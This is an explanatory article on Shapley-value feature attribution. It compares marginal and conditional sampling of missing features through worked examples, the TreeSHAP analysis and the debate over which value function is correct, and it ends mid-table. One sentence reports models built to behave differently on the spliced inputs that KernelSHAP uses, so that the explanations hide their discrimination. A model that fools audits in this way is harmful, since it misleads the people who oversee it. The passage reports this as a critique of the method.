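# Sampling missing features from their conditional distribution for Shapley explanations

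## Shapley values and the problem of a partial input

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a column in a table, a word in a sentence, a patch of an image) a number for how far it moved the prediction up or down. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a low score, an attribution assigns each feature, such as income, existing debt or age, a share of the gap between that score and the average score. The *explained model*, f, is the trained model whose prediction is being explained, and M is the number of its features.

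The split is easy for a linear model because each feature gets its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, give the example f(x1, x2) = 2x1 − 3x2 + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At the input (1/2, 1/3), the prediction equals the average prediction of 4 because the first feature's contribution of +1 cancels the second's contribution of −1.

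Most models people want explained are nonlinear and have interacting features, so hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves can assign credit wrongly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with the logical expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the result at 1, so neither gets any credit, even though together they determine the result. The inputs have to be hidden together as well as separately, which with M features means looking at every subset.

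### The Shapley value

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. Any group of employees is a *coalition*, S, and the *value function*, v, assigns a number to each coalition, in this case the day's profit.

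Let the employees arrive one at a time in random order, and note how much the profit rises when employee j walks in. The average of that rise over all possible orders is j's Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula:

φ_j = Σ over all S without j of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

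The second bracket is the rise in value when j joins S. The first is a weight, the share of the M! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-player coalitions 1/6, and the pair 1/3. Every coalition size carries the same total weight, so what j adds to the empty coalition counts as much as what it adds to the coalition of all the other players.

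Four axioms single out this rule, and Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies them all:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of other games, so is each player's credit.

(Shapley's own list had three entries, with efficiency and dummy folded into one, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* records.)

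Shapley values give the two inputs equal credit in 1 OR 1. If each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the expected output is 3/4 before either value is known and 1 once one input is known to be 1. The first input revealed adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/8.

The uniqueness proof often cited as the reason to prefer Shapley values over other attributions assumes that the value function v has already been chosen. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that researchers have built v from a model in many different ways, with very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is a little strong, since the theorem still determines how credit is split among the features once v is fixed. But it doesn't help in choosing v, and for machine-learning models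 most of the difficulty lies in that choice.

### A model has no output for half an input

To apply the rule to a prediction, we treat the features as the players. A coalition S is then the set of features treated as known, and the others are the *missing features*. When every feature is known, v is f(x), the prediction being explained. When only some are known, the model does not directly give a value for v. A regression formula, for example, cannot multiply a coefficient by a blank. Most models cannot take arbitrary patterns of missing values, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

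So anyone explaining a prediction has to decide what the model would predict from a partial input. This problem is not limited to Shapley values. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, in which each method simulates removing features in its own way. For Shapley explanations, there are four main options.

*Retraining* means fitting a new model for each coalition S, using only the features in S, and taking that model's prediction as v(S). This avoids inventing values for the missing features, but it requires a separate model for every subset of features, and only the one with all the features is the model we want to explain.

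A *fixed baseline* replaces each missing feature with a reference value, such as zero or the average. This takes one run of f per coalition, but the answer can depend on how the data happen to be coded. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs and a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets a credit of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the man and the prediction are the same. Using the average as the baseline fixes this, but the model is then given a person who is half male and half female.

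*Marginal sampling* fills in the missing features many times with values from the data, regardless of the known ones, and averages the predictions. In practice, each sample is a random row of the training data with the known features overwritten by their values from the input being explained. The result is a *splice*, an artificial input that combines parts of two data points.

*Conditional sampling* also fills in the missing features many times and averages the model's outputs, but it draws those features from their distribution *given* the known values. If the known features describe a 19-year-old student, the incomes drawn should be ones that 19-year-old students have.

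Any procedure that does the filling in, good or bad, is an *imputer*.

### Two averages and three meanings of "marginal"

Write x for the input under explanation, x_S for its known values, and X_rest for the missing features, which now vary at random. The two sampling options correspond to two value functions:

v_marg(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] = ∫ f(x_S, x_rest) p(x_rest) dx_rest

v_cond(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ] = ∫ f(x_S, x_rest) p(x_rest | x_S) dx_rest

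Both run the same model on the same known values and differ only in the density that weights the missing values. For both, v(nobody) is the average prediction, so by efficiency the credits add up to f(x) minus that average.

Putting v_marg into the Shapley formula gives *marginal Shapley values*, and v_cond gives *conditional Shapley values*. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the first kind "interventional" and the second "observational". The intervention changes the model's inputs, not the applicant's actual income.

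The word "marginal" is a trap here, because it has three meanings that turn up side by side:

- A *marginal contribution* is the rise v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). This is the economist's "marginal", as in marginal cost, and every Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, conditional ones included.
- *Marginalising* over a feature means averaging it out, under whatever distribution one likes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) recommends marginalising features out with their conditional distribution, which sounds like a contradiction and is just conditional sampling.
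- The *marginal distribution* of some features is their distribution when one ignores all the others. Marginal sampling and marginal Shapley values take their name from this meaning.

### An example with two features

Suppose the model f(x1, x2) = x1 returns its first input and ignores its second. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9, and the input is (2, 2). The prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 2.

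There are four coalitions, and the two value functions disagree about only one of them:

| Known features | v_marg | v_cond |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 2 | 2 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1.8 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 2 |

When neither feature is known, both averages are the mean of x1, which is 0. When x1 is known, the prediction is 2 regardless of x2. The two methods differ in the third row, where only x2 is known. Marginal sampling ignores x2 and draws x1 from its overall distribution, so the average is again 0. Conditional sampling draws x1 from its distribution given x2 = 2. For standard normal features, that distribution has mean 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the average prediction is 1.8.

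There are two orders of arrival, each with weight 1/2. The marginal Shapley values are

φ_1 = ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 2

φ_2 = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 2) = 0

and the conditional ones are

φ_1 = ½ (2 − 0) + ½ (2 − 1.8) = 1.1

φ_2 = ½ (1.8 − 0) + ½ (2 − 2) = 0.9

Both pairs add up to 2, as they must. The marginal values reflect what f depends on, which is only x1. The conditional values reflect how much an observer can learn about the prediction from each feature, and someone who learns only that x2 = 2 already has good reason to expect a prediction near 1.8. Giving credit to x2 doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and in the conditional game adding x2 to the empty coalition changes v. Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model never uses should get a credit of 0.9.

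With a general correlation ρ in place of 0.9, the same arithmetic gives conditional values of 2 − ρ and ρ. At ρ = 0 these equal the marginal values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) states more generally that the two approaches give the same results when features are uncorrelated, but a nonlinear model requires the features to be independent. Independence is a stronger condition in general, though the two are equivalent for normally distributed features. As ρ approaches 1, the two features become identical and the conditional credit splits evenly between them.

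Of the other two options, a baseline of zero gives v = 0 when only x2 is known, which matches the marginal answer. Retraining gives the conditional answer if x1 is also the quantity that the model was built to predict, because the best least-squares prediction of x1 from x2 alone is 0.9 × x2, or 1.8 here.

### Two separate costs

In the example one can work out the average in the third row by hand. With a real model one estimates it by Monte Carlo, that is, by drawing the missing features K times and averaging the predictions:

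v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ f(x_S, X_rest^(k)), for k = 1, …, K

Both value functions use the same estimator but draw samples from different distributions. In the example, x1 given x2 = 2 has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so with K = 100 the estimate of 1.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.1 for the marginal estimate. Conditional sampling therefore needs about a fifth as many draws here for the same precision, if the conditional distribution is known.

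Shapley explanations require a way to remove features from the model's input and a way to cope with the number of coalitions. It helps to treat these as separate problems, and the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues sorts 24 algorithms by how they handle each one.

The number of coalitions is 2^M. For 8 features that is 256, for 20 about a million, for 30 about a billion. At K = 100, an exact calculation with 20 features would take some 100 million runs of f to explain one prediction. The usual way out is to sample coalitions. KernelSHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee, rests on the fact that Shapley values are also the answer to a regression problem: find the φ's for which φ_0 plus the credits of the members of S comes closest to v(S) over all coalitions, in weighted least squares, with the weight

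(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. One can then fit the regression on a random sample of coalitions instead of all of them. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, a paper on a software package for conditional Shapley values, report that two refinements (drawing each coalition together with its complement, and correcting the weights for the sampling) match the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

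None of this reduces the other main computation, which is estimating each v(S) accurately. Marginal sampling needs little computation for this, because it can use the same rows of data for every coalition. The algorithm in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2014 paper takes advantage of this. It picks a random order of the features and a random row of data, builds two splices that differ only in feature j, and records the difference between the two predictions. The average of many such differences estimates φ_j, without requiring an accurate estimate of any single v(S).

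Conditional sampling allows no such shortcut. Each coalition needs its own conditional distribution, so 20 features require about a million of them, and each one depends on the known values of the particular input. These distributions have to be estimated, and using more draws or more coalitions does not remove the estimation error. To study this error alone, Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used data sets with few enough features to include all 2^M coalitions, which avoided the noise from sampling coalitions.

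### Where the definition came from

According to Sundararajan and Najmi's chronology, Shapley's rule was first used in statistics to divide a linear regression's goodness of fit over a whole data set among its features, by refitting the regression on subsets of the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko then applied the rule to single predictions. In 2009, they and a co-author tried retraining the model on subsets of the features. Their 2010 paper instead used one fixed model and averaged its predictions over all possible values of the missing features, treating each value as equally likely.

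In 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko defined the prediction for a partial input as the expected value of f given the known feature values, which is the conditional definition, v_cond. To make the calculation feasible, they then considered only features that vary independently of one another.

Three years later, Lundberg and Lee did the same thing for a far larger audience. They introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and defined its values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation. They then rewrote this expectation as an average over the missing features given the known ones, and replaced that with an average over the missing features alone, with the note "assume feature independence". They called the assumption optional, but their method, KernelSHAP, estimates v_marg, and so does nearly all the software that followed.

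Jullum and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Aas, Jullum and Løland with being the first to identify the mismatch and to supply methods for the conditional version. Jullum is an author of both papers, so he is partly crediting his own work. Of the dozen or so software packages they survey, including the popular *shap* library for Python, almost all compute only marginal Shapley values. One variant of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree-based models, is designed to estimate the conditional values, but they report that it is often severely biased. The *shapiq* library offers a simple regression method for v_cond.

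## What goes wrong when missing features are drawn independently

With marginal sampling, the software runs the explained model mostly on inputs that combine some values from the case being explained with others from a random row of data. Suppose the model's inputs include weight and body mass index, a pair that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional values. If the person weighs 120 kg and the software has to fill in a body mass index, it may draw an index of 19 from a random row. That index is ordinary on its own, but a person weighing 120 kg would have to be 2.5 metres tall to have it.

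### Inputs that never occur

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) explains why this happens in general. Suppose d hidden variables determine all n features of a data point, apart from a little noise. The point can then vary in only d directions, and its features must satisfy n − d equations. For example, height, weight and body mass index have two free directions and one equation, the formula for the index. The region where all the equations hold is the *data manifold*. Conditional sampling stays on it, while splices generally break the equations and end up *off-manifold*.

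When features are more loosely related, the severity of the problem depends on the strength of the relationship. In the earlier example of two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, only about 17% of the marginal draws of x1 fall in the range that contains 95% of its real values when x2 = 2. Some methods draw every missing feature separately from its own column, which also breaks the relationships among the missing features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes the off-manifold problem worse, although the analysts in that study rated this variant the clearest.

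This matters because training controls a model's output only where there are data. The prediction for a person 2.5 metres tall doesn't affect the training error, so it is a side effect of the type of model and the particular training run. It still enters the average v(S), and therefore affects every feature's credit. Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal sampling.

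### Two models that agree on all real data

Suppose two features are always equal, with an average of 0, and the input is (2, 2). The three models below all return 2 for this input, and their outputs match on every other data point that can occur.

| Model | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| x2 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 10x1 − 9x2 | 20 and −18 | 1 and 1 |

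The third model is the first model with 9(x1 − x2) added to its input. Because x1 − x2 is zero for all real data, the two models make the same predictions on real data. Frye and colleagues make the same argument for any model. Each of the n − d equations sets some expression to zero on the data manifold, so adding any of these expressions to any of the model's n inputs doesn't change its predictions on real data. Every model therefore belongs to an n(n − d)-dimensional family of functions that behave identically on the data.

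Models that agree on all real data can still have different marginal Shapley values. Drawing missing features independently can produce inputs that break the equations relating the features in real data, and the models may give different outputs for those inputs. Their conditional Shapley values are the same because v_cond averages a model's output only over inputs that occur in real data.

If two models' outputs differ by at most ε wherever real data lie, then v_cond differs by at most ε for every coalition, and each conditional Shapley value differs by at most 2ε. Marginal values have no such bound. For example, 10x1 − 9x2 and 1000x1 − 999x2 are equal whenever x1 = x2, but the difference between their marginal values can be made arbitrarily large by increasing the coefficients in the same way.

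The marginal values in the table correctly describe three different formulas. But the data give no reason to prefer one formula, so which one training arrives at may be a matter of chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that across 50 models of the same breast cancer data, SHAP's ranking of two tumour measurements flipped in 28% to 48% of cases for four pairs with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence against marginal sampling than it may look, because conditional values split the credit almost evenly between such features, so their order can easily flip too.

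Frye and colleagues tested the argument on 1994 US census records for 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy on the test set was 85%, compared with about 76% for always predicting the more common answer. They compared it with a second network that had the same accuracy and made the same prediction as the first for 98.5% of the people.

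They compared the networks using *global* Shapley values, which average, over the data set, the credit a feature gets for the probability the model assigns to a person's true class. In the second network, the global marginal value of sex was zero. The conditional values, which they estimated with a generative model, were similar for both networks. An auditor who looked only at the marginal values would conclude that switching to the second network had removed the dependence on sex, although almost everyone gets the same prediction from both. But the auditor could not tell from the conditional values which network uses sex in its calculation.

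### An outlier test with a known cause

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a census prediction, so Frye and colleagues also generated artificial data with known explanations. Each data set has 10,000 points with 20 features. Each point has a hidden value, z, set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. For 99% of the points, each feature is z plus normally distributed noise. For the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features are centred on the opposite value. So a point is an outlier because its first five features don't match the other fifteen.

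They did this at eight noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15, and trained an isolation forest (an outlier detector built from random trees) on each data set. Each forest classified every point correctly. Because they had defined the distributions themselves, they could draw marginal and conditional samples without estimating anything. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest Shapley values.

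Marginal explanations were wrong in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. For one outlier at a noise level of 0.05, marginal sampling gave the seventh feature, which was normal, more credit than three of the five abnormal features.

The errors arise because splicing can create outliers. Suppose a point has z = 0 and the coalition contains a few of its normal features, all close to 0. A random row of data has z = 1 about half the time. The splice then has some features near 0 and others near 1, as an outlier does. Frye and colleagues checked this by comparing the forest's outputs on coalitions that contained none of the first five features. The outputs matched those for real inliers when the missing features were sampled conditionally, but followed a very different distribution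 when they were spliced in, and the forest flagged the outliers that splicing had created.

The scoring rule is strict, since a random ranking would put the right five features on top only once in 15,504 tries. The marginal values therefore clearly contained a lot of information about the cause, even at the highest noise level. The rule also treats the process that generated the data as the correct answer, which favours a method that follows the data.

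### Credit that should add up to accuracy

The global Shapley values of all the features add up to the model's accuracy minus the accuracy it would have with no features known. Accuracy here means the chance of being right when the answer is drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. Marginal sampling can give a useful feature a negative value, even though each value is naturally read as the feature's share of that accuracy.

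Frye and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, which one can think of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. Half the patients have a severe case. Of these, 90% get intensive treatment, compared with 10% of the mild cases. The death rates are as follows, and the model reproduces them exactly:

| | Ordinary treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
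| Mild disease | 20% | 10% |
| Severe disease | 90% | 80% |

Intensive treatment lowers the risk of death at either level of severity. But 73% of the patients who get it die, compared with 27% of other patients, because most who get it have severe disease. Marginal sampling does not account for this link between treatment and severity. If we know only that a patient had intensive treatment, half the draws assign mild disease, although only one in ten such patients has it. The average prediction is therefore 45%, when it should be well above the overall death rate of 50%.

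The global marginal values are 0.217 for severity and −0.023 for treatment, and the conditional values are 0.140 and 0.054. Both pairs add up to 0.194. The negative value wrongly suggests that the model would be more accurate without information about treatment. It arises because marginal sampling gives too much weight to the rare combinations. The model is simple and linear, and its outputs on those combinations are correct, so erratic behaviour off the manifold cannot be the cause. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had already warned in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that explanations might be very wrong under strong dependence, even for a simple linear model.

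The conditional value of 0.054 has a direct meaning. The best model that knows only the treatment has an accuracy of 0.606, compared with 0.5 for one that knows nothing. Adding treatment to a model that already knows severity raises its accuracy from 0.692 to 0.694. The average of the two gains is 0.054. Frye and colleagues show that this link holds whenever the explained model is optimal, meaning that its predicted probabilities are the true ones. In that case

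v_cond(S) = ∫ p(y | x_S, x_rest) p(x_rest | x_S) dx_rest = p(y | x_S)

which is what the best possible model trained on the features in S alone would predict.

They also checked the link on survey data about drug use, because real models are not optimal. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs, such as mushrooms and ecstasy. The forest was 82.2% accurate on data where the classes split 57 to 43. With so few possible answers, they could draw conditional samples by picking random people whose answers matched the known ones. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and computed Shapley values from the accuracies of those forests. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values but not with its marginal ones.

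Negative values also occur in real data. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from eight physical measurements whether an abalone (a sea snail) was older than the median age, and it was right 78% of the time. Four of the measurements are weights and three are lengths, all closely correlated, so splices easily produce animals with impossible proportions. One feature received a large negative global marginal value, but the conditional values were positive with both estimation methods the researchers tried.

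### Why TreeSHAP does not solve the problem

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the variant meant for conditional values, draws no samples. It sends the partial input down each tree, following the matching branch when a split uses a known feature. When a split uses a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that took it.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) contains a counterexample with six rows of data. There are two features, each 0 or 1. The rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur twice, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once. The tree splits on x1 first and then on x2, and the only known fact is that x2 = 0. Three rows fit this, and two of them have x1 = 0, so the correct conditional average is

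2/3 × f(0, 0) + 1/3 × f(1, 0)

TreeSHAP starts at the split on x1, where three rows went each way, so it gives each branch a weight of 1/2. These weights come from the marginal distribution of x1, and TreeSHAP fixes them before it reaches the split on x2.

If the tree had split on x2 first, TreeSHAP would have followed the branch for x2 = 0, counted two rows on one side and one on the other, and returned the correct average. The explanation depends on the tree's layout, even when the function and the data are the same. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function but for which path-dependent TreeSHAP picks a different top feature over a sizeable part of the data. It also shows that TreeSHAP's path-dependent results approach neither the marginal nor the conditional values, however large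 the data set. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another such pair of trees.

TreeSHAP in effect conditions a missing feature on the known features above it in the tree and ignores those below. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) describes this as a Markov assumption that follows the path in the tree. In the drug-use test, TreeSHAP's values roughly tracked the marginal values, but they were larger for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the rest. Frye and colleagues attribute this to trees tending to split on the most predictive features first.

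*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* proves that the problem TreeSHAP is meant to solve is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems with no known efficient method. So as far as anyone knows, no algorithm of the same kind can be both fast and exact for all trees.

The other variant, interventional TreeSHAP, does not depend on the tree's layout. It computes exact marginal values for a given set of background rows, so it again evaluates the model on spliced rows. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent TreeSHAP releases use this variant by default.

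### How far apart the two kinds of value are in practice

Most direct comparisons of marginal and conditional values cover a single case, and nobody seems to have counted how often the two lead to different conclusions across many data sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the gap between them can be large when features are correlated, and *The Attribution Impossibility* puts the share of data sets with correlated features at 68%.

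*From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) compared several methods on a model of house prices in King County, Washington. For one house of 1,360 square feet, marginal sampling attributed −$97,000 to the floor area, while conditional sampling attributed −$316,000. The two also disagreed over the whole test set, where, of the three features compared, the marginal values gave particular weight to grade and the conditional values to floor area.

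Some of this may have little to do with conditioning, because marginal sampling also switched from grade to floor area when Xu and colleagues replaced the full training data with a short summary of it. They also had some interest in showing that existing methods disagree, since their paper promotes their own alternative. Two of the three authors work at the property company Zillow, where the third was an intern.

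*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measures how consistent each method's results are across repeated runs. On diabetes data with 79 test cases and eight features, two runs produced the same set of top three features in 83.9% of comparisons under conditional sampling and 77.0% under marginal sampling.

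## Objections to conditional sampling and the replies

The problem with splices is a reason to distrust marginal Shapley values, but it doesn't show that conditional values should replace them. Several researchers think conditional sampling estimates the wrong quantity, even when done well. The debate began in earnest around 2019 and is still unresolved. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between marginal and conditional values a "source of controversy".

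### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the model's output, as in the earlier example with two correlated features. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of the dummy axiom, which they apply to the model f instead of the value function v. Under their version, a feature should get zero credit if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features. They worry that conditional values could mislead fairness audits. Suppose a rule forbids a lender to use sex in its model, and the lender complies. Sex may still get a sizeable conditional value because it is correlated with income, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the lender broke the rule.

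For a feature that the model does use, the credit can have the wrong sign as a measure of the feature's effect on the output. In one of their examples, the model is f(x, y) = 100x + y, and the data contain only the points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally likely. If x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional credit of y falls from about 16 to about −8. The credit is higher at y = 0 because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so knowing that y = 0 implies that x = 1, which adds 100 to the output.

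The reply is that a conditional value measures information: how far learning the feature's value moves one's best guess of the prediction. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace this view to earlier work by Adler and co-authors on auditing models for indirect influence. The standard example is redlining, where a lender bases decisions on neighbourhood, which is a proxy for race. A model that does not use race as an input can still make decisions that correlate closely with race. The marginal value of race is then zero, which is misleading from the information point of view.

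Chen and colleagues show the effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they included the index among the features explained, it received credit under conditional sampling and the other features received relatively less. They suggest using this approach to detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded, but add that a plain correlation analysis can do the same.

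I think the reply succeeds against the audit example, because the auditor can easily rule out the false alarm by varying the feature and checking whether the output changes. However, the auditor can't treat a conditional value as evidence that the model uses a feature.

A harder problem is deciding which features count as players. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average 0, and the input is A = 2 and B = 3. The prediction is 6, and each feature gets 3. Now add a column C that is an exact copy of B but that the model doesn't use. A's conditional Shapley value rises to 4, and B and C get 1 each. A gains because B's value is now known before A is added in two thirds of the orders instead of half. Kumar and colleagues make the general point and note that two fairness audits of the same function could differ only because one included a redundant column.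 Marginal sampling gives an unused copy zero and leaves the other credits unchanged.

The choice of players also explains why Sundararajan and Najmi report that the conditional values of two models don't add up to those of their sum, which would be awkward for a forest of trees. In their example, y gets 22.5 from the model y², nothing from the model x, and 13.25 from the model y² + x. They used only y as a player for y² and only x as a player for x. With both features as players throughout, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25.

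*Asymmetric Shapley values*, a proposed remedy for redundant columns, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes its copy C, C gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues say that this also restores the credits of A and B, but by the arithmetic above it does so only if C must also come after A. They also consider the method too sensitive to how much causal knowledge the user claims. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coin tosses is heads. When the output is 1, each toss gets 1/4. Declaring that the first toss precedes the second, with no influence between them, changes the credits to 0 and 1/2.

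### Setting an input versus observing a value

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal sampling is the correct definition. In their view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but their software correctly used marginal sampling. They think researchers who try to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates are making it worse.

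Their argument uses the distinction between observing and intervening from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make rain more likely. Pearl writes the second case as do(X = x), which means that someone sets X to x, whatever its usual causes would have produced. The argument then runs as follows:

1. To explain an output is to say what each input did to bring it about. So v(S) should be the average output when one *sets* the inputs in S to their values.
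2. The numbers a program receives are distinct from the facts they describe. One can type in an income of $50,000 whatever the applicant earns, and typing it in changes none of the other inputs.
3. The missing inputs therefore keep the joint distribution they had before, and

E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] = v_marg(S)

This derivation relies only on the fact that a model's inputs cause its output, so it requires no knowledge of how income, age and debt affect one another. It also implies that one should draw the missing features together, from whole rows of data, because setting the known inputs doesn't disturb the relationships among the missing ones. According to Heskes and colleagues, Lundberg and his co-authors adopted this argument when they built interventional TreeSHAP.

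The third step follows from the first two, so the dispute is about those. Supporters of the information view reject the first step because asking what a value reveals about a prediction is legitimate and involves no intervention. Heskes and colleagues accept the first step but reject the second. They want an explanation to reflect that changing one feature of the world may change others, so they define a different value function.

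Someone who accepts the whole argument must still evaluate f on splices, which combine feature values from different cases. Janzing and colleagues are right that f's output on a splice is a fact about f, but it's much less clear why that fact should count in explaining a real case. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the splices KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

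Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and marginal sampling a catch-22 and advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings. Some of their criticism applies to both methods. One example is a model with a single input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so x has a Shapley value of 2 under either method. A person with x = 1 might conclude that a higher x would raise the prediction, but 2 is already the maximum.

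### Dependence on the data

In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object that conditional values are too sensitive to the distribution of the features. (Blöbaum and Minorics also co-wrote the interventional argument.) Suppose a bank uses one model in two cities, and income and postcode are more closely related in one of them. Two applicants, one in each city, can then get different conditional explanations even if their details and scores are identical.

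One experiment measured this effect with two normal features that had a correlation of 0.85 and a function that returns the first and ignores the second. For more than 30% of 500 points, the ignored feature had the conditional value that was larger in absolute value. This happens whenever the first feature lies between its average and the value expected from the second, which for this correlation is 32% of cases. In those cases, the prediction expected from the second feature alone is more extreme than the model's actual prediction, and adding the first feature moves the estimate back.

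However, marginal values also depend on the data. In a linear model, for instance, a feature's marginal value changes when its average does. Janzing and colleagues defend this kind of dependence using the function x1 + x2, at a point where both features equal 2 but have different averages. The feature further from its average gets more credit, although the function treats the two alike. They find this sensible because the explanation is about a departure from the average.

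The objection must be that conditional explanations depend on the correlations between known and missing features, not merely that they depend on data. Those same correlations give credit to features the model doesn't use. Anyone who accepts that a feature can earn credit for what it reveals about other features has already accepted this dependence, since how much it reveals differs between populations. The dependence still makes explanations harder to compare across populations.

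### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and give a use case for each.

The first example in "True to the Model or True to the Data?" is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The experiment uses a logistic regression trained to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, the features were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were then replaced with their averages, one after another. The model's log odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal sampling than when it came from conditional sampling.

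The result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is exactly the amount by which the log odds change when that feature is set to its average. The test therefore confirms that marginal values measure what they are defined to measure, which is useful for someone who can alter the inputs one at a time. When a real applicant earns more, however, other features will probably change as well.

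The second case concerns biology, where the model is used only to find out which genes matter. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list than ranking by marginal values, because the conditional values spread credit to relevant genes that the lasso had left out.

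But an elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features, gave about the same benefit with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 laptop. An elastic net is an option only for someone who can choose the model, not for an auditor who has to explain an existing one. Chen and colleagues also tested only linear models.

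Another objection is that being true to the model is the better choice for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. The phrase "true to the model" exaggerates the difference between the two approaches, because conditional values also use only the model being explained. They describe how it behaves on the population it serves, while marginal values describe how it behaves on a wider set of inputs, many of which it will never receive.

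### Compromises and what each one requires

Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice by defining new value functions. These differ in what one must estimate before using them:

| Value function | How it treats missing features | What it needs besides f and the data |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Draws them from rows of data | Nothing |
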